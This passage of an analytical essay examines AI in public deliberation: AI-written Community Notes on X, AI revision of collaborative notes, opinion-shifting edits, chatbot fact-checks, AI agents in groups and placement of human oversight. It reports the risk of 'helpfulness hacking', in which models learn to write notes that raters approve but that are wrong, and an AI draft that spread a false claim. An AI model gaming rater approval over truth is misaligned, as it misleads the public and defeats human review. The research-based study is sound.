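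X shows a note when its helpfulness score passes about 0.4, according to Indicator, an online publication. Note B would appear and note A would not, although both have the same average rating. Similarly, approval from a lenient rater who calls nearly everything helpful adds little to any one note's score.

Like the consensus score in Polis, this method rewards agreement between groups that usually disagree. Roughly 90% of notes never appear, mostly because they get too few ratings for a verdict.

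### AI notes against human notes

Purnell (2026) analysed the first seven months of data in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a paper for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes stricter regulation of online moderation. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. Of these, 18.0% were shown to the public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The AI notes also took less of the volunteers' time, with 304 ratings for every note shown, compared with 908 for human notes.

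Li and Bakker's field experiment found a smaller advantage for AI notes, and a disadvantage on one measure. From November 2025 to January 2026, they ran their own AI writer, which used Grok-4-fast to research posts and GPT-5-mini to write the notes. It produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these with the 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13.1% appeared, compared with 18.0% of the human ones.

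This comparison puts the AI notes at a disadvantage because fewer people rated them. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. X let AI accounts see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so people often wrote their notes first.

A note with few ratings also gets a lower score, because the software pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero to avoid relying on a handful of opinions. For illustration, suppose this pull had the weight of five extra ratings of zero. A note that deserved 0.45 would score 0.37 after 22 ratings and stay hidden, but 0.41 after 51 ratings and appear.

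Li and Bakker tried to correct for this in several ways:

- **Individual ratings.** The AI notes did better with every political group. Neutral raters called them helpful 90% of the time on average, compared with 77% for human notes. Among right-leaning raters the figures were 73% and 67%.
- **The same raters.** Using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). The share that would have appeared did not differ significantly.
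- **Similar timing.** When an AI note and a human note on the same post came within an hour of each other, 21.6% of the AI notes appeared and 22.8% of the human ones, again no significant difference.

Only 814 of the posts had both an AI note and a human note. When Li and Bakker weighted these posts equally, the AI note scored higher in 46% of the pairs they could compare. With equal exposure, this AI's notes were probably about as good as human notes, and individual raters liked the AI notes somewhat better.

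*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) compared notes across X between February and May 2026 and found other gaps.

| Comparison | AI notes that appeared | Human notes that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Purnell: all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues: all notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker: notes on the posts their AI chose | 13.1% | 18.0% |
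| Li and Bakker: notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

About 9% of human notes across X appeared, compared with 18% of human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker's AI chose. Much of the AI's advantage in the first two rows therefore probably comes from choosing posts where a note is likely to succeed, rather than from writing better notes.

AI accounts have good reason to choose posts carefully, because X limits how many notes each account can submit based on its hit rate, which is roughly the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. An account with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. People can write about any post. About 18% of their notes say that a post is not misleading,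 which AI accounts cannot do. But these notes explain little of the gap, because even if none of them appeared, the human rate on the rest would be only about 11%.

The results also depend on the measure and the period. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), a Tow Center for Digital Journalism analysis of the first two months, looks only at notes with a verdict. Raters seemed to find AI notes helpful about as often as human ones. On a similar measure over seven months, Purnell found success rates of 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. The AI writers may have improved, or better ones may have joined.

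Software wrote some of the "human" notes. Indicator found that the most active contributor at one point was an account tied to a cybersecurity startup that automatically publishes warnings about crypto scams.

### What the raters never see

By June 2026, one AI writer produced more than half of the notes that appeared on X. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for the company, built this "Community Writer". It wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared, but took up only 22% of the ratings. It works in four steps:

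1. A model predicts from a post's content, author and popularity whether a note on it would win approval, and drops posts that look unpromising.
2. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, research the remaining posts and either draft notes or decline.
3. Further models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike.
4. The remaining notes go to the volunteers. Another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

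X's largest feed of candidate posts supplied 682,889 posts in 28 days. The Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 (1.3%). Most of the others presumably needed no correction, but the first filter alone dropped about a quarter of the posts in that feed on which a human writer's note succeeded. People made up for those omissions because they can write a note on any post. If AI did all the drafting, nobody would know about the omissions.

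The models learn from past ratings to propose notes that raters tend to approve. This saves volunteers a lot of time, but a true correction is unlikely to be approved if one side will dislike it, so the software may never submit it. Raters have the final say, but only over notes the software has already selected by predicting their ratings. When the software deletes a note after three ratings, it makes the final decision itself, since a note normally needs at least five ratings before raters can reject it.

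Very few people control this selection. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X therefore writes about half of the visible notes on its own platform.

Miller and colleagues have published the code for the Community Writer, which must use the same interface and pass the same tests as any outsider's AI writer. People also still contribute a good deal, since 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI proposal. Despite these safeguards, a consistent slant in which posts the software ignores would not show up in the ratings, because people can only rate notes that have been written.

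### When people suggest and AI revises

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes. A volunteer requests a note, Grok drafts it, and other volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes. The system then "decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement", according to X's announcement, quoted in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. The AI controls which of the raters' suggestions go into the note, though raters still control whether it appears.

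De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of these notes, on 10,600 posts. They used one language model to sort the suggestions by type and another to judge whether the next version reflected them. The AI was most likely to adopt factual corrections, extra context and criticism of sources, and it rarely adopted subjective judgements about whether a post deserved a note. Source criticisms had the highest adoption rate, at 37.7%, compared with 1.2% for value judgements and 4% for comments that objected to AI writing notes at all.

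The AI's preference for checkable suggestions seems sensible, since almost half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable, but it may lead the AI to disregard some of the most useful ones. In Purnell's data, the most common complaint in "not helpful" ratings of AI notes was that the note wasn't needed. This complaint appeared in 50.6% of those ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, although the post was just a joke.

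When the AI did act on a comment about whether or how a note was needed, the next version's helpfulness score rose about as much as after a challenge to a factual claim. Criticisms of sources, which the AI adopted far more readily, brought no clear improvement. These results come from only 285 revisions, and other factors could have caused the changes in score. Still, an organiser who lets AI revise a text should review the suggestions it rejected, especially those that question the approach rather than a detail.

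The revisions helped on average, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes appeared to the public. If that figure counts every version separately, the rate per post is still about 3%. Part of the reason may be that these notes were on neglected posts, since 76.5% of the posts had no other note. The notes also had few raters, with a median of five, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

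Those who did take part were more experienced and more politically polarised than other raters. Helping to rewrite a text takes more effort than voting, so it may attract a narrower group.

### What approval proves

The volunteers have a good record on accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. People wrote those notes, though, and the subject has plenty of reliable sources. Raters have also stopped obvious AI mistakes. The Tow Center found AI notes that called Donald Trump a private citizen during his second term as president, and raters approved none of them.

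But a high score shows only that people who usually disagree found a note helpful. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which AI learns to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. Training models on past ratings could encourage this. The comparisons by Purnell, De and colleagues, and Li and Bakker wouldn't reveal the problem, because they measured how raters responded, not whether the notes were true. To detect it, someone would have to check a random sample of approved AI notes against the evidence.

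Organised groups can also interfere. CJR reports that a conspiracy theorist asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate a note "not helpful" after it had won approval. About a day later, the note lost its helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign was the cause, but the method does seem vulnerable to such campaigns, because a group needs support from both sides to get a false note approved but may be able to block a true one by turning one side against it.

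A missing note is even weaker evidence of whether a post is true. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reports that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims about the US midterm elections examined by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. A reader who sees no note can't tell whether nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, or one side rejected it.

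Drafts can also do harm before anyone approves them. In October 2025, an AI account proposed a note wrongly claiming that a new video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but volunteers could see the draft, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz used the claim in a post that he later deleted. By November, the account was the most prolific contributor to Community Notes, according to Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. A council runs the same risk when its staff circulate an unchecked AI summary "for comments only".

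Human decisions also take time. In Purnell's data, notes that got a verdict took about six hours to get it, whether a person or an AI had written them. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that a correction has typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. This delay is a serious weakness on social media but matters much less for a consultation that lasts weeks.

### Whether volunteers will keep going

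The arrangement depends on unpaid people continuing to rate notes, and Community Notes was losing contributors before AI writers arrived. Indicator reports that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024.

AI could speed up this decline. Indicator's researchers compared people whose first note scored just above 0.4 with people whose first note scored just below. Getting a note published made people about 5% more likely to write another. If AI notes take up raters' attention, fewer human notes will be published and fewer of their writers will return. The effect is small, but some of the people who leave are probably raters too.

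Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones rather than replace them. The number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% between September 2025, before the AI writers joined, and September 2026. But their own figures cast some doubt on this argument. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of the notes that appeared, as it had in June, the number from all other writers fell by about 11%. Some of those other writers were also AI accounts, so the number of human notes appearing probably fell by more than that.

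That doesn't prove AI pushed people out, because the programme was already shrinking. The number of notes people wrote also held fairly steady until March 2026, according to Purnell. X could get better evidence by keeping AI writers off a random selection of posts for a few months and seeing whether people write more notes on those posts.

### From a note to a summary or a settlement

A note is short enough to check in a minute or two. The AI notes in Li and Bakker's experiment averaged 36 words, usually with a link to a source. A two-page summary of the local plan consultation has about 1,000 words, so an organiser could divide it into 28 passages of similar length, link each one to the comments behind it, and ask randomly chosen residents whether the passage matches the comments. With ten ratings per passage and 90 seconds per rating, this would take seven hours in total, which is little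 work when 1,000 people can share it.

This would be a good way to catch invented claims and slanted wording, but not omissions. On X, anyone who thinks a correction is missing can write one, and residents could likewise propose missing passages. But the 20 objectors would then depend on the votes of the other residents, many of whom might decide that a passage about the clinic isn't needed.

The scoring method wouldn't protect the objectors from a false statement either. Suppose the summary says "Clinic users can manage with a short detour", and the 20 objectors rate this as not helpful while the other 980 residents rate it as helpful. If the 20 are spread evenly between supporters and opponents of the plan, leaning can't explain their votes. The average rating is 0.98, and subtracting the overall mean of 0.3 from the earlier example gives a score of 0.68, so the statement passes easily.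 The method protects both sides of the main disagreement, but not a small group whose problem has little to do with that disagreement.

Even less of the method applies to a settlement. In the dispute over the café, outsiders can't rate a draft because they can't see what the builder and the owner said in private, and their approval wouldn't matter anyway. Each party can block the deal alone, and that protects them better than any score would.

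But like the raters, the parties can judge only the proposals they see. If an AI mediator offers only terms that it expects both to accept, it may leave out a deal in which the owner pays early for a lower price, because it predicts that the owner will refuse. The builder would then never learn of this option, and the owner would never have the chance to accept it.

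## How an assistant becomes an arbiter

A summarising or drafting tool gains the power to decide what a group thinks when people stop doing the work themselves, even though no rule grants it that power. Officials read a summary instead of the comments, a committee edits the AI's wording instead of writing its own, and someone accepts a chatbot's answer to a question of fact. A resident might even send an AI agent to a consultation rather than attend. Each of these is a reasonable choice for a busy person. But a few models now serve many forums, so a slant in one model can push all the forums that use it in the same direction.

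### The only record and the default wording

A summary has the most power when the original comments are no longer available. To protect privacy, a council might delete the recordings of its 125 table discussions after a month but keep the two-page summary for years. If somebody later asks whether any resident warned about the clinic, the summary is the only evidence, and it mentions nothing more specific than "accessibility". The summary then determines what residents are taken to have said, although nobody decided to give it that role.

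Wording can become fixed in a similar way. Suppose the AI's draft recommends that the council "improve accessibility on the street". An official copies the phrase into a report, a councillor copies it into a motion, and it ends up in a building contract, where it is taken to mean lower kerbs. Anyone along the way could have changed it, but they would have needed a reason and probably a conversation with whoever approved it last, whereas leaving it alone took no effort.

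### Edits that lean the same way

An AI can influence a debate even if people use it only to polish their own words. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They asked the models to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored the stance of each text before and after the rewrite, on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

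The edits shifted opinions in consistent directions, and models from different companies mostly shifted them the same way. In one set of posts on six topics, Google's Gemma 3 12B made the posts more favourable to every topic except atheism. These results exclude edits that reversed the writer's position, since few people would publish those.

The six topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the lean may be general positivity rather than political bias. Even general positivity could do harm if a council's website offered to improve residents' comments, because the rewording could soften their objections before anyone read them, much as a summary can after they are submitted.

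An organiser can't reliably tell which way a model's edits will lean by asking for its opinion. Models that expressed a more favourable opinion on a topic tended to edit posts in that direction, but the correlation was only moderate (0.41). On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but edited posts against it.

Software, not people, rated the edited posts. It scores a text by how closely the text resembles posts from each side, and polished writing might resemble one side's posts because of its style. As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the models' instructions, and the scores moved as expected. This makes it less likely that the scoring produced the whole effect, but human ratings would be a better test.

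### How a small bias could spread

To work out what might happen when many people use the same editor, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread. Everybody starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, a person's new opinion is a mix of her starting opinion and the average opinion she reads in other people's posts. The AI has edited those posts. In symbols:

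new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion of the people she reads

edited opinion = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here λ (lambda) is her stubbornness, the weight she keeps giving to her starting opinion, and m is the share of an opinion that survives editing. The AI's neutral point, ν (nu), is the opinion it would leave unchanged. The AI has the same effect as an invisible neighbour who talks to everyone and whose opinion never changes.

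Take λ = 0.3, m = 0.8, an average starting opinion of 0.5 and a neutral point of 0.7. A single edit moves the average by (1 − 0.8) × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. This is the one-off bias. The effect then builds up as people respond to one another's edited posts:

| Round | Average opinion people hold | Average opinion in their edited posts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.540 |
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.575 |
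| 3 | 0.552 | 0.582 |
| Eventually | 0.564 | 0.591 |

People read posts that lean slightly, so their own next posts already lean slightly when the AI edits them. The shift stops because everyone keeps giving some weight to their original opinion.

If everybody is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, a formula gives the final shift directly. It is the one-off bias multiplied by

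(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With these numbers, the factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.59, so the one-off bias of 0.04 becomes a shift of about 0.064.

The result depends heavily on stubbornness. With λ = 0.6, the factor falls to 0.59 and the final shift is 0.024, less than the shift from a single edit. When 80% of an opinion survives editing, the network amplifies the bias only if λ is below about 0.44. Residents who have argued about a road for years may well be more stubborn than that. People with no firm view on a new subject are probably easier to sway.

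Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million connections. They gave the users invented opinions and based the AI's edits on the ones Gemma had made. In one set of simulations on abortion, 60% of users had the AI edit all their posts. The average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and the largest shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was greatest when opinion was nearly balanced and the AI favoured the smaller side.

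The 8.9 comes from a model, and nobody has observed such a change in real people's opinions. In the simple formula, a factor that high is possible only if people weight their starting opinion at about 0.1 or less. A multiple can also be large because the number it multiplies is small. The simulated users accept every edit, never notice a pattern and hear no news from outside the network. The simulations are a good reason to measure small biases in widely used tools, but we can't use them to predict how far a real population would move.

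### One line of instructions

The lean in these tools comes partly from their design. X's "Explain this post" feature uses its chatbot, Grok, to give readers background on a post. X has published the feature's instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could send them to Grok themselves. They did this five times for each of 78 posts, 39 supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion. Grok returned three short claims each time, for a total of 1,170. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then labelled every claim as for, against or neutral.

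Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts favouring abortion rights. When a post opposed abortion, most of the claims backed it and 4% opposed it, compared with 35% and 10% when a post favoured abortion rights. After adjusting for repeated measurements of the same posts, the gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

The instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good response. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed each guideline in turn and reran the test. Only one affected the lean: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who disapproves.) Including this line widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant.

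This is fairly convincing, because the posts and the model stayed the same and only the instructions changed. However, the posts date from 2016 and cover a single subject, and a language model did the labelling. Outsiders also have to trust that the published instructions are the ones X really uses.

X's staff can rewrite that line whenever they like, and a reader who presses the button sees three bullet points and none of the instructions. The line doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have foreseen this effect, but this is steering whether or not they intended it.

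Changing the instructions can also reverse a model's lean. In the editing tests, models generally made posts about abortion more favourable to it. When Tsirtsis and colleagues put increasingly conservative viewpoints into the instructions, that lean weakened and then reversed.

A firm that sells summarising software to councils also writes instructions for it. Even a harmless-sounding instruction such as "focus on constructive suggestions" could make the software keep "please add a crossing" and drop "please don't close the road". A council that has never read its supplier's instructions doesn't know what it has asked the software to do.

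### Asking a chatbot who is right

Many people now publicly ask chatbots to settle factual disputes. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports that users of X made about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and the AI search service Perplexity between February and September 2025. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading an AI fact check shifted people's beliefs about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies.

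The verdict partly depends on which chatbot people ask. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a larger sample of 188 posts from the same research, with figures of 57.9% and 59.3%. Grok may therefore agree with fact-checkers nearly as often as they agree with each other. But if fact-checkers often disagree about a post, a one-word verdict from a chatbot or a person leaves out that disagreement.

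Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok gave about thirty answers for every questioned post that carried a Community Note. Where it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. X doesn't display notes confirming that a post is true, so a reader who wrongly doubts a post has almost nowhere else on X to check it.

Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. The lack of sources matters more than the error rate for anyone running a discussion, because without a source to check, a group can only trust or distrust a claim.

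Chatbots' accuracy varies a good deal with the question. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, which is worrying because people see them unasked. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found several models repeating false claims even after it had published corrections. Breaking news seems especially risky. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists false statements by Grok about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran.

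Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims, in which the models struggled until researchers supplied relevant evidence. Some of that evidence has to come from people. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that when Grok got wartime content right, it sometimes cited Factnameh, a professional fact-checking group.

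Local facts are often poorly documented, so they may be harder for a chatbot to check than famous hoaxes. Suppose a resident raises the clinic problem at her table. A neighbour asks a chatbot, which finds an old web page and answers that the clinic has two accessible entrances, but one of them has had steps since a refurbishment. The resident is right, but she has to argue against an answer that sounds official, and the group may move on to parking before she can.

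*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,735 exchanges with Grok and identified "truth arbiter" as one of the roles people give it. Even so, chatbots don't yet have the last word online. Half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days. People used Grok to support their side of an argument in 18.9% of exchanges and argued with it in 13.5%. In a meeting of eight people, by contrast, everyone hears the answer, and contradicting it in person takes some courage.

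### AI agents as members of the group

So far, the AI has had a special job, such as editing or checking facts. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI joins a group as an ordinary member. Each group had 24 members, some human and some AI, who did not know which were which. In every round, the software paired them at random, and both partners wrote a description of the same abstract shape. They then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. After 40 rounds, Chen and colleagues measured how alike the group's descriptions had become.

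| AI agents among the 24 members | Similarity of final descriptions | Whose style the group moved towards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | People's |
| 3 | 0.75 | Mostly people's |
| 8 | 0.53 | Mostly the agents' |
| 12 | 0.59 | Mostly the agents' |
| 18 | 0.73 | The agents' |

Three agents seemed to help people agree on a description of their own, while eight or twelve made agreement harder. With eighteen, the group agreed strongly again, but on the kind of description the agents used. Groups with few agents used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with the most agents used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in that group were less happy with the final description, even though they had adopted it.

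The agents brought this about without arguing for it. Their descriptions started out much more alike than the people's did, because the agents ran on the same model. They also changed their descriptions less from round to round, so people who wanted to match their partners kept meeting the same style. People were at first reluctant to copy a partner they took for an AI, but this reluctance disappeared where agents were in the majority.

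When agents made up a third of the group, Chen and colleagues credit them with 60.7% of the final shared vocabulary. That score already adjusts for the size of each side, so it should be compared with 50%, which would mean equal influence per member, and not with a third. The agents had more influence than their numbers alone would explain, but not nearly twice as much.

The design also limits what an organiser can learn from the experiment. The condition with the fewest agents had three agents, and the condition with the most agents had six people, one group's worth in each case. Groups differ by chance, so researchers need to reproduce the dip in the middle before anyone picks a "safe" share of agents. The game also rewarded people for matching their partners, whereas a resident who depends on the clinic has a strong reason not to.

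The basic mechanism could still work in an online consultation. If 300 of 1,000 comments came from agents running on the same model, they would probably resemble one another more than the human comments did. A tool that looks for common themes would easily find the themes in the agents' comments, and the 20 clinic comments would look even more unusual by comparison.

### Sending an agent instead

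Habermolt, a public website, lets people leave deliberation entirely to an agent. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views and checks for open discussions as often as she has chosen. If its notes seem sufficient, it writes an opinion on her behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. It can do this without her knowing that the discussion exists. The site then chooses a winner by the Schulze rule, which the Habermas Machine also uses. When someone adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents update their rankings, so some of the votes behind a result are placeholders.

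*Habermolt* reports on 159 agents that produced 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions were more alike when agents wrote them from their notes alone (average similarity 0.745) than when they first interviewed the user on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

This probably happens because the model falls back on its usual answer when the notes don't cover the question. But only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and the people who completed one may have had more unusual views to begin with. For the local plan, a resident's notes might cover her job, her politics and her dislike of traffic, but not which entrance she uses at the clinic. Her agent might then support the road closure in her name.

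Users can edit everything their agents write, and the site sends them a weekly email pointing to a recent action that may misrepresent them. But of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have read their agent's opinions and liked them. When a user corrects her agent's notes, the change affects only future opinions, and she has to find and fix the old ones herself. She therefore has more to correct when her agent takes part in more discussions.

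The agent's opinion counts before its user has seen it, so this isn't human-in-the-loop review. The designers warn that agents could "quietly distort collective outcomes while creating the appearance of broad participation". For example, a council might report that 1,000 residents took part when 900 of them had never heard of the plan.

### The argument over legitimacy

Critics of AI in deliberation object to its scale, opacity and private ownership, and worry that people who rely on it may lose civic skills. Defenders reply that human chairs and editors steer discussions too, that people can audit and rerun an AI, and that without AI most citizens would never be heard.

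Human chairs steer discussions too. Officials softened consultation reports long before language models existed, and a chair who dislikes conflict may cut off the resident with the clinic problem. But the biases of different people partly cancel out. Suppose 125 chairs each lean by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, in random directions. Their average lean would typically be only about 0.01. If one model runs all 125 tables with a lean of 0.04, the average lean is 0.04. Using models from several suppliers may not fix this, because the models Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way. The objection about scale is a good one, but it applies to anything all the tables share. For example, a firm that trains all 125 human chairs could give them a shared bias as well.

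The defenders are right that AI is easier to test than a person, and in this respect it can be less opaque. Tsirtsis and colleagues roughly removed one of Grok's instructions and ran it again on the same task, whereas nobody can remove one of a chairwoman's beliefs and have her chair the same meeting again. But the test was possible only because X had published the instructions, and it revealed a slant on abortion because the researchers had chosen to look at abortion.

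Unlike Zaghouani's challenge procedure, expert testing also doesn't give participants a way to object. A resident can ask a chair why he moved on so quickly, and the chair has to give some answer in front of the group. She can ask a chatbot the same question, but its explanation may have little to do with what produced the summary.

Private ownership seems to be the critics' strongest point. A company can change how a feature treats millions of posts by editing one line, or it can withdraw the feature. In 2026, LinkedIn dropped an AI tool for improving posts that it had offered for more than two years. A public body could avoid this dependence by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers and publishing the instructions. Public control determines who may correct a bias and who has to answer for it, but it doesn't remove the bias. The public body would still have to check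 for it, since eight of the nine models in the editing tests had downloadable weights.

The worry that AI will weaken civic skills has the least evidence behind it. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, compare listening, reasoning and working through disagreement to muscles that weaken without use. They report that practitioners describe an AI summary handed back to a group as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and what they said. They judge a tool by whether people can still do the task once it is gone. They regard transcription and translation as doing almost no harm to people's skills, a first-pass summary as a possible trade-off, and leaving AI to make sense of a discussion as self-defeating.

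That is a sensible way to sort tools, but few researchers have run the test. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on how tools might harm people's thinking is not yet established, and that they often have to reason about whether a tool will help or harm. One result described earlier suggests a benefit: groups discussed things somewhat better after their members had reflected with a chatbot. But nobody checked whether they would still do so a month later without it. An organiser could find out by having half the tables write their own summaries and giving the other half AI summaries, then asking everyone to summarise a later discussion unaided. Agents like Habermolt's are a clearer case, because a person who never enters a discussion gets no practice.

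The defenders' best argument is that AI could let more people be heard. Enríquez and colleagues point out that town halls favour people with time, confidence and a talent for speaking, and tend to exclude shift workers, working parents and people who speak another language. A council that can afford ten moderators can seat about 80 residents, but with AI it could take in the views of all 1,000.

But the tool can take in a comment that has no effect on the summary. Zaghouani proposes testing single clauses by deleting comments and running the tool again. The same test would show whether the 20 clinic users had any influence. If the summary reads much the same without those residents' comments, they had little or none.

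The smaller meeting might serve them better than it first appears. If the council picked 80 of the 1,000 residents at random, it would have an 81% chance of including at least one of the 20, who could explain the problem to her neighbours and answer their questions. But if only one were picked, the other 19 would have no say, and she might be too shy to speak. AI would improve on this if it found all 20 comments and showed those 80 people the objection in the residents' own words.

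## Where to place human oversight

A person who checks only the finished summary has little information with which to correct earlier mistakes, such as a moderator cutting off a resident's objection about a clinic or software filing it under "accessibility". It therefore makes sense to place checks throughout the process and give each one to the people most likely to notice a mistake. For the clinic objection, those are usually the residents who raised it.

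### Which decisions need a person

Nobody can check everything the AI does, so an organiser can decide what people should check by asking how much harm an error would do, whether anyone would notice it, and whether anyone could still undo it.

- If an error would be serious, and people either couldn't see it or couldn't undo it, a person should approve the output before it takes effect.
- If an error would be obvious and easy to reverse, the AI can act first and people can correct it afterwards.
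- If an error would be hidden but do little harm, staff can check a sample.

AI can manage a speaking queue with little supervision, because a resident who loses her turn notices at once and a supervisor can give it back. A person needs to approve the summary for the council before it is sent, since readers can't tell from the text what it omits, and a decision based on it, such as closing a road, can take months to reverse. Any text that draws on a mediator's private sessions also needs approval before it is shared, even in a small dispute, because the other side can't unlearn a secret.

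*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers criteria for deciding when a company or government should hand a decision to the public, and these can also be used to judge the stakes. The criteria are whether the decision burdens third parties, whether those people can reasonably opt out, and whether the effects are large enough to justify the expense. The stakes of the road closure are higher by the first two criteria, because it burdens the clinic's users in a way it doesn't burden most residents, and they can't opt out. Organisers have a reason to rate the stakes low, so someone outside the project team should check their ratings.

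### Before the discussion

The organiser starts by listing what AI may and may not do. One facilitator told Chwalisz and colleagues that clustering ideas into themes is the heart of the process, and others had noticed participants' energy drop when AI did it. For the local plan, AI could transcribe, translate and draft, while each table decides for itself which objections are still open. The list should also cover software that staff don't think of as part of the process, such as automatic summaries in the meeting app.

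A named official should then write the AI's instructions and publish them, along with any that the supplier has added. Open-source software makes this easier. Pei, Enríquez and colleagues explain in *DELIBERATION.IO* that administrators of the platform Washington, D.C. used in 2025 can change the AI's instructions themselves and share the design of a deliberation with others. Zaghouani also proposes that moderators and participants' representatives sign a document in advance that limits how far the software may favour agreement over coverage of minority views.

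The tool also needs a test before anyone relies on it. Weinberg wants independent tests to show that a tool protects dissenting and rare contributions about as well as people do without AI, and would bar any tool that fails. That is a sensible standard, but it requires people to summarise the same comments by hand. A council could run a test that takes less work, using an old consultation that its staff know well. An analyst adds ten specific objections, each from about 2% of respondents and in varied wording, and counts how many appear in the summary. The supplier shouldn't see the objections beforehand. Weinberg also reports that public bodies routinely waive their right to audit such tools or exercise it poorly, so the council should settle its audit rights before it signs the contract.

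### Telling people about the AI

People should learn about the AI from the invitation, because that is when they decide whether to come. Some will probably stay away as a result. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany about twelve jobs in a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Each person read descriptions of six jobs, three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. After each description, they rated their interest in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

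Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the job, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. These effects are fairly small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. They shrank to little or nothing among people who expected AI to benefit society or saw few risks in it. Perceived risks made nearly twice as much difference as expected benefits. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation based on these attitudes to AI.

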